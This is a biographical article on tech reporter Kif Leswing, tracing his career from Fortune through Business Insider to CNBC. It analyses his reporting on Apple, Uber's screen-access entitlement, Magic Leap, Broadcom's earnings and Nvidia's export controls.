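# Kif Leswing: Technology Reporter at Business Insider and CNBC

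## Education and first reporting jobs, to early 2016

Kif Leswing is an American technology journalist. He wrote for the business magazine Fortune in 2015 and early 2016 and covered Apple and consumer technology at Business Insider until 2019. He then joined the business news network CNBC, where chips and artificial intelligence later became a large part of his work.

A staff technology reporter is an employee of a news outlet who finds, checks and writes stories about technology companies and their products. A freelancer does the same work but sells it story by story. Stories may draw on company announcements, earnings reports, market research, interviews, tests of new products, or another outlet's story that readers will want explained. An editor reviews the copy and often writes the headline. The byline names the author, who gets credit for the story and is responsible for it. A news website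 can also use bylines to collect each author's stories on one page.

Most staff reporters have a beat, the companies or subjects an editor assigns them. A reporter who follows the same company for years learns its people and habits, and can tell when an announcement is actually news. Hiring notices show how outlets assign beats. When Fortune hired six journalists from the technology site Gigaom, Nusca (2015), in *Fortune bulks up on technology coverage, hires 6 Gigaom veterans*, introduced each by subject, with Barb Darrow on cloud computing, Katie Fehrenbacher on energy technology, and Jeff John Roberts on technology law and policy. Four years later, Roush (2019), in *CNBC.com hires 13 new staffers, names news editor and weekend editor*, reprinted a similar announcement by Jay Yarow, executive editor of CNBC.com, who assigned Leswing Apple and the wider hardware industry, which makes physical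 computing products, from phones and headsets to chips and servers. Leswing's headlines at Fortune don't suggest such a clearly defined beat.

### Oberlin, Gizmodo and Wired

Leswing has a bachelor's degree in economics from Oberlin College in Ohio. According to the announcement that Roush reprinted, he got his start covering gadgets as an intern at Gizmodo, a technology news blog, and Gawker Media, the New York blog publisher that owned it. Yarow gave no dates for the degree or the internship.

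The evidence for Leswing's work at Wired, the technology magazine, is weaker. Qwoted's profile *Kif Leswing*, on a service that connects reporters with people to interview, lists Business Insider, Wired and Gizmodo as places where he had covered technology, without job titles or dates. He may have been on staff at Wired, an intern, or a freelancer with a handful of pieces.

Neither biography mentions Fortune, although it is the best documented of his early jobs. The magazine's author listing, *Kif Leswing*, includes 76 stories.

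| | CNBC announcement, April 2019 (Roush) | Reporter profile, undated (Qwoted) | Author listing (Fortune) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberlin, economics | Yes | Yes | No biography |
| Gizmodo | Yes, as an intern | Yes, role not given | |
| Gawker Media | Yes, as an intern | No | |
| Wired | No | Yes | |
| Fortune | No | No | 76 dated bylines |
| Business Insider | Yes, "the last three years" | Yes, no dates | |
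| Length of career | Not given | "seven years" | |

These gaps are not contradictions, since short professional biographies are selective and Qwoted's list opens with the word "including". But both biographies leave out an outlet that ran 76 of his stories, so they could leave out others too, and neither can serve as a complete list of employers. They agree about Oberlin and Gizmodo, but reporters usually supply these details themselves, so the two biographies don't count as independent confirmations.

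The "seven years" in Leswing's Qwoted profile makes a start around 2012 or 2013 plausible, but isn't enough to date it more precisely. Counting back from the newest story listed, dated June 22, 2020, gives 2013. However, the biography may be older than that story, since profiles of this kind often keep an old biography above a list of stories that updates automatically. If Leswing wrote the text when he joined CNBC in 2019, the count starts in 2012. It is also unclear whether the seven years include the internship.

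### Fortune, August 2015 to January 2016

Fortune was building up its website at the time. In the staff message that Nusca published in April 2015, the magazine's editor, Alan Murray, said the site had just under 17 million visitors in March, more than double the number in June 2014, when Fortune.com became a standalone site. The six Gigaom hires joined a technology team of eleven. Leswing was in neither group, and his first listed story came more than four months later, on August 27.

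That story, *Meet the dark horse of the wearables market* (Leswing, 2015), was about a cheap fitness band made by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Leswing highlighted a surprising finding from a new report by the market research firm IDC. Xiaomi had shipped 3.1 million Mi Bands in the second quarter of 2015, which gave it 17.1% of the world market for wearable devices, behind only Fitbit and Apple. The band had no screen and could not tell the time, but it cost $15 and ran for 30 days on a charge. Leswing argued that a band this cheap might tempt back people who had given up on a Fitbit, and that the growing middle class in developing countries could afford it.

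He also called Ramon Llamas, a research manager at IDC, whose answers gave reasons to doubt the idea of a dark horse. Llamas told him that about 97% of the bands were going to buyers in China. He added that Americans hardly knew the brand and that people want to try on a wearable before they buy it, which Xiaomi's online store did not allow. Leswing included all of this and noted that IDC's figures covered only one month of American sales. The article predicts only that the Mi Band "might" disrupt the market, and its evidence would not support a much stronger claim.

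According to the dates on the listing, Fortune ran five of his stories in September, eight in October, 24 in November, 32 in December and five in the first week of January. From November 3 onward he averaged more than one story per working day. Fortune attached no job title to his byline, so it is hard to say whether he was on staff throughout. The increase could reflect a move from occasional to full-time work or a busier news desk.

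The subjects changed along with the pace. The table below counts each of the 76 headlines once, under what seems to be its main subject.

| Main subject of the headline | Aug 27 to Nov 2, 2015 | Nov 3, 2015 to Jan 7, 2016 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices from companies other than Apple | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Telecoms (phone carriers, cable, Wi-Fi) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Regulation, policing and politics | 0 | 6 | 6 |
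| Apple | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Everything else | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 16 | 60 | 76 |

Until early November, Leswing wrote mostly about gadgets. Of the 16 stories Fortune lists from those weeks, 13 concern devices, including Samsung and Motorola smartwatches, a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Microsoft's Surface Book laptop and the BlackBerry Priv phone. Only 15 of the next 60 concern devices, and the largest group is miscellaneous. Fortune published his stories on European stock market flotations on November 30, Adobe's retreat from its Flash software on December 1, and the charitable plans of the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim on December 4. On December 11 alone, it published his stories about Android tablets, an eBay service for unwanted Christmas presents, and Senator Ted Cruz's campaign use of Facebook likes.

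The government stories are almost as scattered. One was about fines that the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, never collected. Another covered an early antitrust inquiry into the cable company Comcast's local advertising business, and a third was about Canadian police and hackers. The telecoms stories have more in common. They repeatedly cover T-Mobile's combative chief executive, John Legere, and price wars among the American phone carriers.

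Some of these classifications are judgment calls. The Mi Band story counts here as a device story, though it is nearly as much about China, and a piece on why drones could no longer fly near airports might belong under regulation. Moving a few headlines would not change the overall pattern. Apple was not yet Leswing's beat. Only five headlines are chiefly about the company, and they cover minor news: a price cut on the iPhone 5s in one country, a holiday gift to employees, and free overnight shipping before Christmas. Yet 11 of the 76 headlines name Apple or one of its products, often to compare a rival with it, as with the Samsung smartwatch "dripping with Apple envy". Apple was already the standard for consumer hardware, so a reporter on the subject could hardly avoid it.

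This looks like general assignment reporting, in which a reporter covers whatever news comes up that day. The makeup of the team may partly explain it, since Fortune already had specialists in cloud computing and energy technology, and none of the 76 headlines is plainly about either subject. Leswing did write about regulators, though, even with Roberts covering law and policy.

### Two stories from November 20, 2015

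On the morning of November 20, Fortune published two of Leswing's stories about two hours apart. One was a product review, and the other explained a report published elsewhere.

The explainer *Why China Wants to Build Its Own Smartphone Software* (Leswing, 2015) starts from a Wall Street Journal story, which it credits. The Journal reported that China's Ministry of Public Security had chosen companies including ZTE and Alibaba to create a mobile operating system, the basic software that runs a phone. Spreadtrum, a Chinese chip company, was reportedly making a processor to go with it. The first phones would be plain models for police officers and other officials in sensitive jobs, perhaps with no camera or Wi-Fi. The official motive was fear of "back doors", hidden ways into a device that American agencies might have asked American companies to install.

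Leswing added that Google's Android and Apple's iOS ran nearly 97% of smartphones, and that even Chinese brands relied on American parts, with many of their phones using Qualcomm processors. As a desktop precedent, he cited NeoKylin, a Chinese alternative to Windows that Dell said ran on 40% of the PCs it sold in China. He noted that the suspicion was mutual. A panel of the US House of Representatives had called the Chinese manufacturer Huawei a security threat, while a British report from earlier in 2015 had concluded that its equipment was not one. He took no position on whether American companies had built back doors, but he reported Apple's denial.

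Leswing's main argument comes near the end of the piece, which separates the public reason for the phone system from an economic one. China had kept Google and other American internet companies largely out of its market for years, and domestic firms such as Baidu had grown into multibillion-dollar businesses with that protection. A phone system that began with the police could likewise become a rival to Google and Apple. The inference is reasonable, but Leswing quoted no one to support it, and the Baidu comparison is weaker than it sounds because keeping out a foreign website is simpler than replacing an operating system that domestic phone makers already build on.

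The article also shows signs of haste. It describes the developers as state-owned, which Alibaba was not, and in a passage about keeping American firms out, it uses "the company" where it should use "the country". Such mistakes are common when a reporter files several stories in a day. He had three on the site that day, the third about holiday delivery services from Amazon and Google.

In his review *Samsung's Oculus-powered Gear VR is the Best Money Can Buy*, Leswing (2015) tested a $99 virtual reality headset that Samsung had developed with Oculus, a specialist in the field. The wearer clips a Samsung phone into the front to serve as both screen and computer. Fortune lists two other stories by Leswing on virtual reality that month, one from November 9 about a New York Times app that gave some people double vision and one from November 12 about two cable companies' bets on the technology.

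Much of the review describes what it was like to use the headset. The Oculus store had about 100 apps but no search field, and many of the games were demos. There was no YouTube app, and wearers couldn't use YouTube's Android app in the headset either, because the Oculus software started automatically when the phone clicked into place. Typing a Netflix password by looking at each letter in turn was a nuisance. The phone could get hot, and individual pixels were easy to see. Leswing liked passthrough, which uses the phone's rear camera to show the wearer the surrounding room, and thought it could become essential for any such headset, though he admitted he mostly used it to check his phone.

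His most careful comparison of the Gear VR was with Google Cardboard, the very cheap alternative, because he explained the reason for his verdict. Cardboard relies on the phone's motion sensor. The Gear VR has its own, more finely tuned sensor, so the picture follows the wearer's head more smoothly, which makes nausea less likely.

Leswing also noted that the $99 headset worked with only four recent Samsung phones, which started at $600 without a contract, and that a game controller added about $50. A buyer without any of this equipment would therefore pay roughly $750. His advice was much more qualified than the headline's "the Best Money Can Buy." He recommended the headset to people who already owned one of the phones, but advised people who mainly wanted games to wait for the Rift, the more powerful headset that Oculus planned for 2016.

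The last story on the listing, dated January 7, 2016, covered T-Mobile's response to accusations of throttling, or deliberately slowing customers' connections. Fortune's headline quoted Legere's one-word answer, "Bullsh-t". If Yarow's "three years" is about right, Leswing was at Business Insider by that spring.

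## Apple and consumer technology at Business Insider, 2016 to 2019

After general assignment work at Fortune, Leswing spent about three years covering technology companies at Business Insider, an online business news outlet. When CNBC.com hired him, its managing editor, Jeffrey McCracken, told the newsroom that Leswing had broken news and written features on Apple, Magic Leap and other technology companies. Roush (2019) reprinted the announcement in *CNBC.com hires Leswing to cover Apple*, but it does not give his job title at Business Insider. Praise is to be expected in a hiring announcement, but two stories from 2017 show what his work involved.

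Apple and Magic Leap were both hard to cover. Apple often doesn't answer reporters' questions. Magic Leap, a Florida startup, had worked in secret since 2010 and raised almost $1.4 billion without showing the public a headset, according to ETCentric's *Leaked Photo Shows Magic Leap Augmented Reality Prototype*.

A reporter who gets nothing useful from a press office can look for people inside the company who will talk or hand over material, usually anonymously. A leak can produce an exclusive, a story that one outlet publishes before any other. But readers then have to trust the reporter's judgment of a source they can't identify, who may be mistaken or may want to hurt the company.

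Outside researchers' findings are easier to check, because a security researcher can examine a published app's code without the company's help and others can repeat the work. Documents such as internal emails, court records and regulators' orders show what someone wrote at the time, but not whether the writer was right.

### Uber's access to the iPhone screen

On October 5, 2017, Business Insider published a story about an unusual favor Apple had done for the ride-hailing company Uber. In *Apple Gave Uber's App 'Unprecedented' Access to a Secret Backdoor*, Leswing reported that Uber's iPhone app had a permission that could let it record the user's screen without the user's knowledge. The magazine Entrepreneur republished the story with Leswing's byline. The version in Business Insider's Indian edition, *Apple gave Uber's app 'unprecedented' access to a secret backdoor* (2017), is time-stamped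 3 a.m. on October 6, when it was still the afternoon of October 5 in New York.

Apple calls such permissions entitlements. Nearly every iPhone app has some, because an app needs the matching entitlement to use a service such as Apple Pay. 9to5Mac (2017) explained that the system is meant to give each app only the access it needs, so that malicious code inside an app can do less damage. Outside developers can turn on most entitlements themselves. Apple reserves others, called private entitlements, for its own software and normally rejects outside apps that contain them.

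Will Strafach, a security researcher, found a private entitlement, a type of permission, named "allow-explicit-graphics-priority" in Uber's code. He told Leswing that he had checked tens of thousands of other apps and found it only in Apple's own. Another person, whom Leswing did not name, said that none of the other 200 top free apps used private entitlements.

The technical details are clearer in Gizmodo's *Researchers*, a story by Kate Conger on the same discovery. Luca Todesco, another researcher, told Conger that the entitlement gave the app full control over the framebuffer, which holds the color of each pixel on the screen. An app that can read the framebuffer can copy whatever the user is looking at, including passwords, and can make a recording by copying it repeatedly. Uber's app might have been able to do this while running in the background, and so might a hacker who broke into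 Uber's network.

Conger also raised the possibility, which Leswing left out, that Apple had restricted the entitlement to Uber's own app. In that case Uber could have copied its own maps but not, say, a bank's login page. Neither story describes a test that would show whether Apple had done this.

Uber said early Apple Watches were too weak to draw its maps, so the iPhone drew them and sent the finished image to the watch. Uber spokeswoman Melanie Ensign told Leswing that later updates had made the arrangement unnecessary and that Uber was working with Apple to remove the code. The next day, Uber told Gizmodo that only version 8.2 of its app had ever used the entitlement. MacRumors' *Uber Removing Apple-Granted API* (2017) includes a later statement from Uber that an update released that Friday had removed it.

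Apple did not comment, so Leswing guessed at its motive. Apple had demonstrated Uber's app on stage when it launched the watch in 2015, and he thought senior managers had probably approved the permission. Conger suggested that Apple, which had given developers only about four months to prepare their watch apps, may have helped Uber meet the deadline. Both presented their explanations as possibilities, but two days later *Uber Says It's Removing Secret Screen-Viewing Access to iOS Devices* (Rash, 2017) gave the stage demonstration as the definite reason. Apple had not answered Rash either.

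No one showed that Uber had misused the access. Strafach looked for signs of malicious use and found none, and Leswing mentioned the lack of evidence in his third paragraph. Misuse was still possible, because the assurance that the code had only ever drawn maps came from Uber itself, and it is easier for an outsider to see that an app has a permission than to learn everything the company did with it over two years.

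Leswing's word "backdoor" is too strong for these facts, because Apple controls access to the iPhone's private features and had granted the permission itself. "Secret" is easier to defend, since the app's consumer information did not disclose the access.

Leswing ended his story by explaining why an unused permission mattered more in Uber's app than it might have in others. He cited a New York Times report that Uber had tagged and tracked individual iPhones even after their owners had wiped them. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had privately threatened to remove the app from the App Store over this, at a meeting that reportedly took place in early 2015, around the time of the watch launch. Leswing also cited text messages from a lawsuit, in which Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said he had continued to meet Cook. Apple also had an indirect financial interest in Uber through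 its investment in the Chinese company Didi Chuxing, which had merged with Uber's Chinese business.

Strafach inferred "some kind of extremely special relationship" from the timing. A hurried product launch would also explain these facts, and none of this background shows why Apple granted the entitlement.

The story was not exclusive to Leswing. According to Rash, Strafach had announced the discovery on Twitter, and MacRumors credited Gizmodo with that day's headlines. But other writers used Leswing's version. The next morning Bach (2017), in *Apple Gave Uber Access to a Secret Feature*, relied on Business Insider to explain private entitlements to readers of Fortune, Leswing's former outlet. The blog post *Apple Granted Uber a Background Screen Recording Entitlement* (2017) later added a pointer to Leswing by name. It also quotes the developer Daniel Jalkut, who raised a problem that went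 beyond Uber. He said that an app's list of entitlements helps Apple decide whether to approve the app, but that users, whose security is at stake, can't easily see the list.

### The Magic Leap photo

On February 10, 2017, Business Insider published an exclusive about Magic Leap, a startup developing an augmented reality headset, which adds digital images to the wearer's view of the real world. *This is what secretive billion-dollar startup Magic Leap has been working on* (2017) presented a picture from an unnamed source as the first public photo of a working prototype. The person in the picture wore a headset wired to a backpack full of circuit boards and cables, and held a large battery pack in one hand.

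Leswing almost certainly wrote the story. The Indian edition's copy has no byline, but neither does its copy of the Uber story. It ends with a request for readers who know anything about Magic Leap to email "the author" at a Business Insider address beginning "kleswing". It also credits Steven Tweedie with editing and additional reporting. Because the evidence for Leswing is an email address rather than a byline, it is safer to credit Business Insider.

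The photo was relevant to the main doubt about Magic Leap, which was whether it could shrink its technology into something a person would wear. Microsoft's HoloLens already fitted entirely into a headset. In December 2016 the technology news site The Information had reported that Magic Leap's executives overstated the quality of their device and that a prototype was inferior to rivals such as HoloLens, according to Fortune (2016).

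Business Insider's source called the device in the photo "PEQ0". PEQ stood for "product equivalent", according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked Magic Leap AR device 'isn't what you think'* (2017). The source said the photo showed the device as it was in early January and that Magic Leap had improved it since. The company was hurrying to finish a working prototype for a board meeting the following week, where its chief executive, Rony Abovitz, would demonstrate more finished equipment with belt packs instead of a backpack.

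Business Insider also quoted a December email from Abovitz to employees. He wrote that he had recently used a "PEQ0b" from the company's third small production run, and that PEQ1 to PEQ5 were still to come. The email is good evidence that the PEQ series existed and that the company was still far from finished. But the quoted passage does not describe the equipment in the photo, so the identification depended on the source.

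Magic Leap declined to comment before publication. On Sunday, February 12, Abovitz replied on Twitter that the photo showed a research and development test rig that collected data about rooms. In tweets that UploadVR (2017) reproduced, he said the data was for the company's machine vision work, which needed information about lighting, textures and surfaces. UploadVR had warned that no one at the company had confirmed the photo. Abovitz now acknowledged that the equipment was Magic Leap's, though its purpose remained in dispute.

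Neither account came with enough evidence to decide the matter. The source was anonymous, and a still photo can't show what a machine does. Abovitz knew the equipment, but he had good reason to play down an embarrassing picture days before a board meeting. He said the actual device was much sleeker, but HotHardware's *Magic Leap CEO Says Leaked Hardware Prototype Isn't Its Augmented Reality Wearable* noted that the company had released no photos to support him. The two accounts may overlap, since engineers could have collected room data with an early prototype, though Abovitz did not say they had.

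Business Insider could have been more careful and attributed its first description of the photo to its source. Instead, it told readers that the photo showed a working prototype, then admitted two paragraphs later that it had tried to authenticate the information with Magic Leap and got no comment. Dave Smith of Business Insider promoted the story on Twitter with even less restraint, announcing a "SCOOP!!!" and joking that the final version would be ready by 2040.

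On Sunday morning, Morris (2017) added Abovitz's denial to his Fortune article, *First Photos of Magic Leap Augmented Reality Prototype Leaked*, but the word "prototype" remains in the headline.

Magic Leap unveiled its headset in December 2017. Kaufman (2018) reported in *Magic Leap Reveals AR Headset, Its First Step to End Reality* that the goggles connected to the Lightpack, a small computer worn on the hip. The design fits both the source's prediction of belt packs and Abovitz's claim that the real product was much smaller than the equipment in the photo. But the December design can't show what the backpack was for in January, so the dispute over the photo remains open.

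The unveiling does support Business Insider's broader judgment that Magic Leap was far from having a product it could sell. Ten months after the photo, the company still had no price or exact release date, according to Morris (2017) in *Magic Leap (Finally) Unveils Its First Augmented Reality Headset*. It planned to release a version for developers and early adopters in 2018. But Morris also cited people who had tried the headset and said it worked, so the more serious suspicion that the company had no real technology looked much weaker.

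### Stories republished by Entrepreneur

Besides Apple and Magic Leap, Leswing covered internet regulation, office property and emoji for Business Insider, in stories that Entrepreneur republished. Entrepreneur's editors chose stories they thought would suit their readers, so the selection shows the variety of his daily work but not how he divided his time.

| Date of the news | Subject | Leswing's main material |
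|---|---|---|
| October 5, 2017 | Uber's access to the iPhone screen | Outside researchers, Uber's answers, earlier reporting |
| November 22, 2017 | Plan to end net neutrality | Draft order from the regulator |
| Mid-October 2018 | Apple's new bagel emoji | Emojipedia and complaints on Twitter |
| December 17, 2018 | Google's New York campus | Google's blog post |

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The Federal Communications Commission, which Leswing had covered at Fortune, released a 210-page draft order to reverse its existing policy. In *Here Are the Rules the Government Just Proposed to End Net Neutrality*, Leswing identified the most important legal change as moving broadband from Title II of the Communications Act to Title I, which would treat providers as information services instead of public utilities.

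He then explained that the label mattered because providers such as Comcast and Verizon could experiment with fast lanes for some apps and, at least in theory, block others, while the Federal Trade Commission would get more authority to police their handling of privacy. Leswing gave the date of the vote, December 14, and linked to the full order so that readers could check his summary. SiliconANGLE's *The FCC's net neutrality proposal is here* (2017) described the draft as just as bad as critics had feared. Leswing mentioned the disagreement but did not take a side.

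In *Apple Changed Its Bagel Emoji*, Leswing reported that Apple had redrawn the image after people complained online that it looked like a frozen supermarket bagel. The new version had a more realistic texture and cream cheese. He explained that the Unicode standards group defines each emoji, but every technology company draws its own version. Leswing wrote that Apple had "apparently" listened to the complaints, which was appropriately cautious because his evidence was that the redesign came after them. Reisinger (2018), in *Apple Has Finally Fixed Its Bagel Emoji*, covered the same change for Fortune and credited The Verge with reporting it earlier.

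Leswing's *Google Is Planning a Huge $1 Billion Campus in New York* took nearly all its facts from a blog post by Ruth Porat, Google's chief financial officer. Google would spend $1 billion on a campus of 1.7 million square feet across three Manhattan properties, move into the first buildings in 2020, and make room for at least 7,000 more employees. Dobush (2018), in *Google Investing $1 Billion in New York City Campus*, reported the same announcement for Fortune that morning. Leswing added context by noting Amazon's plans for large offices in Queens and Arlington, Virginia, and Apple's expansion in Austin, Texas.

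Entrepreneur's author note under the Uber and net neutrality stories describes Leswing as a contributing writer for Fortune since 2015, although both stories first ran at Business Insider. The note was probably out of date, but it gives some reason to think he was never on staff in his previous job at Fortune, because contributing writers are often freelancers.

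## From Apple to chips and artificial intelligence at CNBC, since 2019

CNBC hired Leswing to keep covering Apple. In the announcement of March 4, 2019, which Roush reprinted, McCracken made him a staff reporter focused on "Apple and the broader hardware industry". He would start that month in Englewood Cliffs, New Jersey, where CNBC has its headquarters, and move later in the year to San Francisco, within about an hour's drive of Apple and the chip company Nvidia. He was still in New Jersey on April 8, when Yarow's announcement, also reprinted by Roush, put him on the Technology team. McCracken also wrote that Leswing comes from northern Virginia, plays table tennis and supports the Washington Nationals baseball team.

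Leswing's beat covered the "broader hardware industry," which included chips, so he could report on Nvidia from his first day without a new assignment. He had less reason to in 2019, when Nvidia still earned more from graphics cards for video games than from data centers, and Apple was the obvious focus of the beat.

### From phones to data centers

Public indexes list most of Leswing's CNBC stories by headline and date only, so they show what he covered but not how well. In August 2022 he was writing about both Apple's product events and Nvidia's quarterly results. He was therefore already covering chips three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made artificial intelligence a daily news subject. The AI boom then gave him much more to write about chips.

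The clearest early sign of this shift is his February 23, 2023 article, *Meet the $10,000 Nvidia chip powering the race for A.I* (Leswing, 2023). In it, he introduced CNBC's readers to the A100, an AI chip, or processor used to train or run artificial intelligence models. He opened by calling the chip "one of the most critical tools in the artificial intelligence industry".

The A100 is a graphics processor, a type of chip that engineers first designed to draw images. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits a screen with millions of pixels. Training an AI model also takes an enormous number of multiplications, many of which can run at the same time. One chip is rarely enough, and at the price in Leswing's headline, a thousand would cost $10 million, not including servers, buildings or electricity.

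Nathan Benaich, an investor, recommended the article on Twitter two days later and mentioned that it used data from the State of AI Report's Compute Index. Benaich publishes that report, so he had an interest in the article doing well, but his post shows that Leswing had used figures from outside Nvidia. Nvidia had launched the A100 in 2020, although Benaich called it new, and the news was how badly AI companies now wanted it.

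Nvidia's financial results show why a hardware reporter would turn to chips. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $44.1 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025. Data centers accounted for $39.1 billion of that, or 89%, and data-center revenue had grown 73% in a year.

By late 2025, AI affected nearly everything on Leswing's beat. Prowly, a media database, lists 11 recent CNBC headlines under his name, all undated but about events between mid-November and early December. Six are about companies that supply hardware for AI. Three of these are about Nvidia, and the others are about the server maker Dell and the chip companies Micron and Marvell. Of the remaining five headlines, four are about Apple and one is about a device that OpenAI was planning. Prowly gives his subjects as "Computers & Technology" and "Apple Products", which fits his work in 2019 better than his work in late 2025.

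All four Apple headlines are about senior people leaving. Two cover the retirement of the company's AI chief and the choice of a successor who had worked at Microsoft and Google. The summary under these two also mentions experts who thought Apple had fallen behind its peers in investing in AI data centers, chips and models. The other headlines cover the departures of the design executive Alan Dye, who had worked on the "Liquid Glass" redesign of Apple's software, and of the general counsel and policy chief.

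In the Micron story, the data center boom affected people who build or upgrade their own computers. Micron had stopped selling memory to consumers because AI companies wanted so much of it. OpenAI, meanwhile, was moving toward consumer hardware. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not say what the company was making, only that it should feel calmer than a smartphone. Leswing's years of covering phones and headsets helped prepare him for such a story, since he had seen Magic Leap promise a new kind of device long before it had one to sell.

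CNBC reorganized its technology coverage in early 2026. On February 26, Roush (2026) reported in *CNBC tech reporter Kovach is departing* that Steve Kovach, who covered large technology companies including Apple and Microsoft, was leaving in a restructuring. Kovach had come from Business Insider in 2018, a year before Leswing, and later worked in television. Less than four weeks after the first report, Roush (2026) announced in *CNBC taps Sigalos to cover Apple and Alphabet* that MacKenzie Sigalos had joined the San Francisco bureau as a correspondent covering Apple and Alphabet, including the AI chips such companies develop for themselves.

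Neither notice mentions Leswing. CNBC already had two people writing about Apple, and the timing suggests that Sigalos took over from Kovach. Her assignment overlaps with Leswing's on Apple and chips, so it may have changed how they divide the work, but it is not evidence that he changed jobs. In June 2026 he covered a Qualcomm data-center processor for CNBC.

### Broadcom's results, December 2025

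Much of a chip reporter's year follows the earnings calendar. Companies listed on American stock exchanges report revenue and profit every quarter, and reporters have to find the important figures within minutes. Leswing covered results from Dell, Micron and Broadcom in 2025. Broadcom, which sells chips and business software, is a good example because its earnings release is detailed enough to check the main figures.

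On December 11, 2025, Broadcom reported its results for the quarter that ended on November 2. Leswing's story for CNBC compared revenue of $18.02 billion with an expected $17.49 billion, a difference of about 3%.

The expected figure is an average of sales forecasts by analysts at banks and research firms. Data providers collect these forecasts, and each provider's average depends on which analysts it includes. AP's *Broadcom Inc* (2025) used an average of $17.5 billion from ten analysts surveyed by Zacks Investment Research, almost identical to CNBC's figure. When averages differ more, one outlet can report that a company beat expectations while another reports that it missed.

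The comparison is useful to investors because a share price already reflects what they expect, so a company can grow quickly and still disappoint them. But analysts start from the company's own forecast, and executives have good reason to keep it modest because missing it is embarrassing. Broadcom had also beaten its own forecast, according to Converge Digest. Beating expectations by 3% is therefore good news but hardly surprising.

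Leswing's revenue figure of $18.02 billion was correct. Broadcom (2025) reported $18,015 million.

| Billions of dollars | Quarter to November 2, 2025 | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue | 11.07 | 8.23 | +35% |
| Software revenue | 6.94 | 5.82 | +19% |
| Total revenue | 18.02 | 14.05 | +28% |
| Profit before tax | 6.87 | 3.76 | +83% |
| Tax benefit | 1.65 | 0.44 | +273% |
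| Net income | 8.52 | 4.32 | +97% |

Software brought in 39% of Broadcom's revenue, so the company was a less pure bet on AI than Nvidia. Its net income was higher than its profit before tax because it recorded a tax benefit of $1.65 billion instead of an expense. The business was doing very well, but not as well as one would think from the near doubling of its net income alone.

Many earnings stories use adjusted profit, which leaves out items that management considers unhelpful for judging the business. On that basis, Broadcom earned $1.95 a share, against the $1.87 analysts expected, according to AP. The adjustment excludes the tax benefit and $2.2 billion in stock pay to employees. AP wrongly described the figure as adjusted for "one-time gains and costs". Broadcom also had $2.3 billion in stock pay the previous quarter, and it tells investors not to assume that the excluded items are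 unusual or won't recur.

The forecast probably mattered more to investors than anything in the past quarter. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, expected AI semiconductor revenue to double from a year earlier, to $8.2 billion in the quarter ending February 1, 2026. That would be about 43% of the $19.1 billion in total revenue he forecast. The $8.2 billion includes custom accelerators, which are AI chips that Broadcom develops for particular customers, and Ethernet switches, the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work together. News stories often call all of this "AI chips", which is slightly too narrow.

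A forecast is also much weaker evidence than a result. Broadcom told investors that actual results would vary from its guidance, perhaps materially. Such warnings are standard, but some of the risks Broadcom listed deserve a reporter's attention, including the loss of significant customers and changes in the timing of their orders. Demand for custom accelerators comes from a few very large buyers, so if one of them delayed a data center, Broadcom could miss its forecast through no fault of its own.

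These figures don't show whether the buyers will earn enough from AI to justify what they spend. Supplier revenue shows that customers are spending, but it could look the same in a boom or a bubble. Leswing's headlines show that he was following this question. His takeaways from Nvidia's November results began with "Bubble talk". Investors had doubts about Broadcom, whose shares fell despite record revenue. Converge Digest attributed the fall to market jitters, an explanation that is hard to test.

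First earnings stories leave some things out because reporters write them quickly. Broadcom held its conference call with analysts at 2 p.m. Pacific time on the day it released its results, so a reporter who had just published the main numbers then had to listen for news in the executives' answers. Websites usually update the same story during the call. Prowly's list seems to include a story updated this way. Its headline is simply "Nvidia reports third-quarter earnings after the bell", but its summary already quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describing sales of its latest chips as "off the charts".

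### Nvidia and the limits on sales to China

Chip reporting became political as well as financial because the United States restricts which chips China can buy. These export controls forbid companies from selling certain products abroad or require them to get a government license first. In April 2025, Leswing covered Nvidia's response after the government halted some of the company's chip sales to China.

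Nvidia had designed the chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden administration's rules, as Lim (2025) explained in the Fortune article *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*. Those rules mainly limited computing power, so Nvidia could still sell a slower chip with fast memory. On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 too.

The new requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of them, according to Nvidia's filing (2025). Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Both are important in large AI systems. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

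The license requirement stopped the sales, though it was not formally a ban. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. In its May results, Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue.

The headline on Leswing's story gave Nvidia's position. In a statement on April 16, the company said it followed the government's export directions "to the letter", according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). This is normal when a company's response is the news, and the attribution makes clear who is speaking, but people who read only the headline see Nvidia's defense without the accusation. Leswing's "generation ahead" headline about Nvidia and Google that November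 also attributed the boast to Nvidia.

On the same day as Nvidia's statement, the House Select Committee on China accused Huang, in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), of ordering a modified chip "specifically to exploit regulatory loopholes" after the October 2023 rules. The committee also said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable AI model had alarmed American investors that winter, had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and may have obtained some of them by evading the controls.

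The two sides disagreed less about the design of the H20 than their language suggests. A loophole is something the rules allow, so if Nvidia built the chip to fit the limits, it complied with them. The committee's real complaint was that Nvidia had defeated the purpose of the limits, which the government could fix by changing the rule, as it had just done.

Nvidia's statement does not rule out smuggling, because a manufacturer can obey every rule and still have customers who resell its chips. Nvidia said products it sold through Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not to China. To check this, the lawmakers asked for information on customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and on who was ultimately using the chips. The lawmakers had not proved that chips were diverted. The figure of 60,000 chips came from the analysis firm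 SemiAnalysis, and the committee said only that DeepSeek "may" have evaded the controls.

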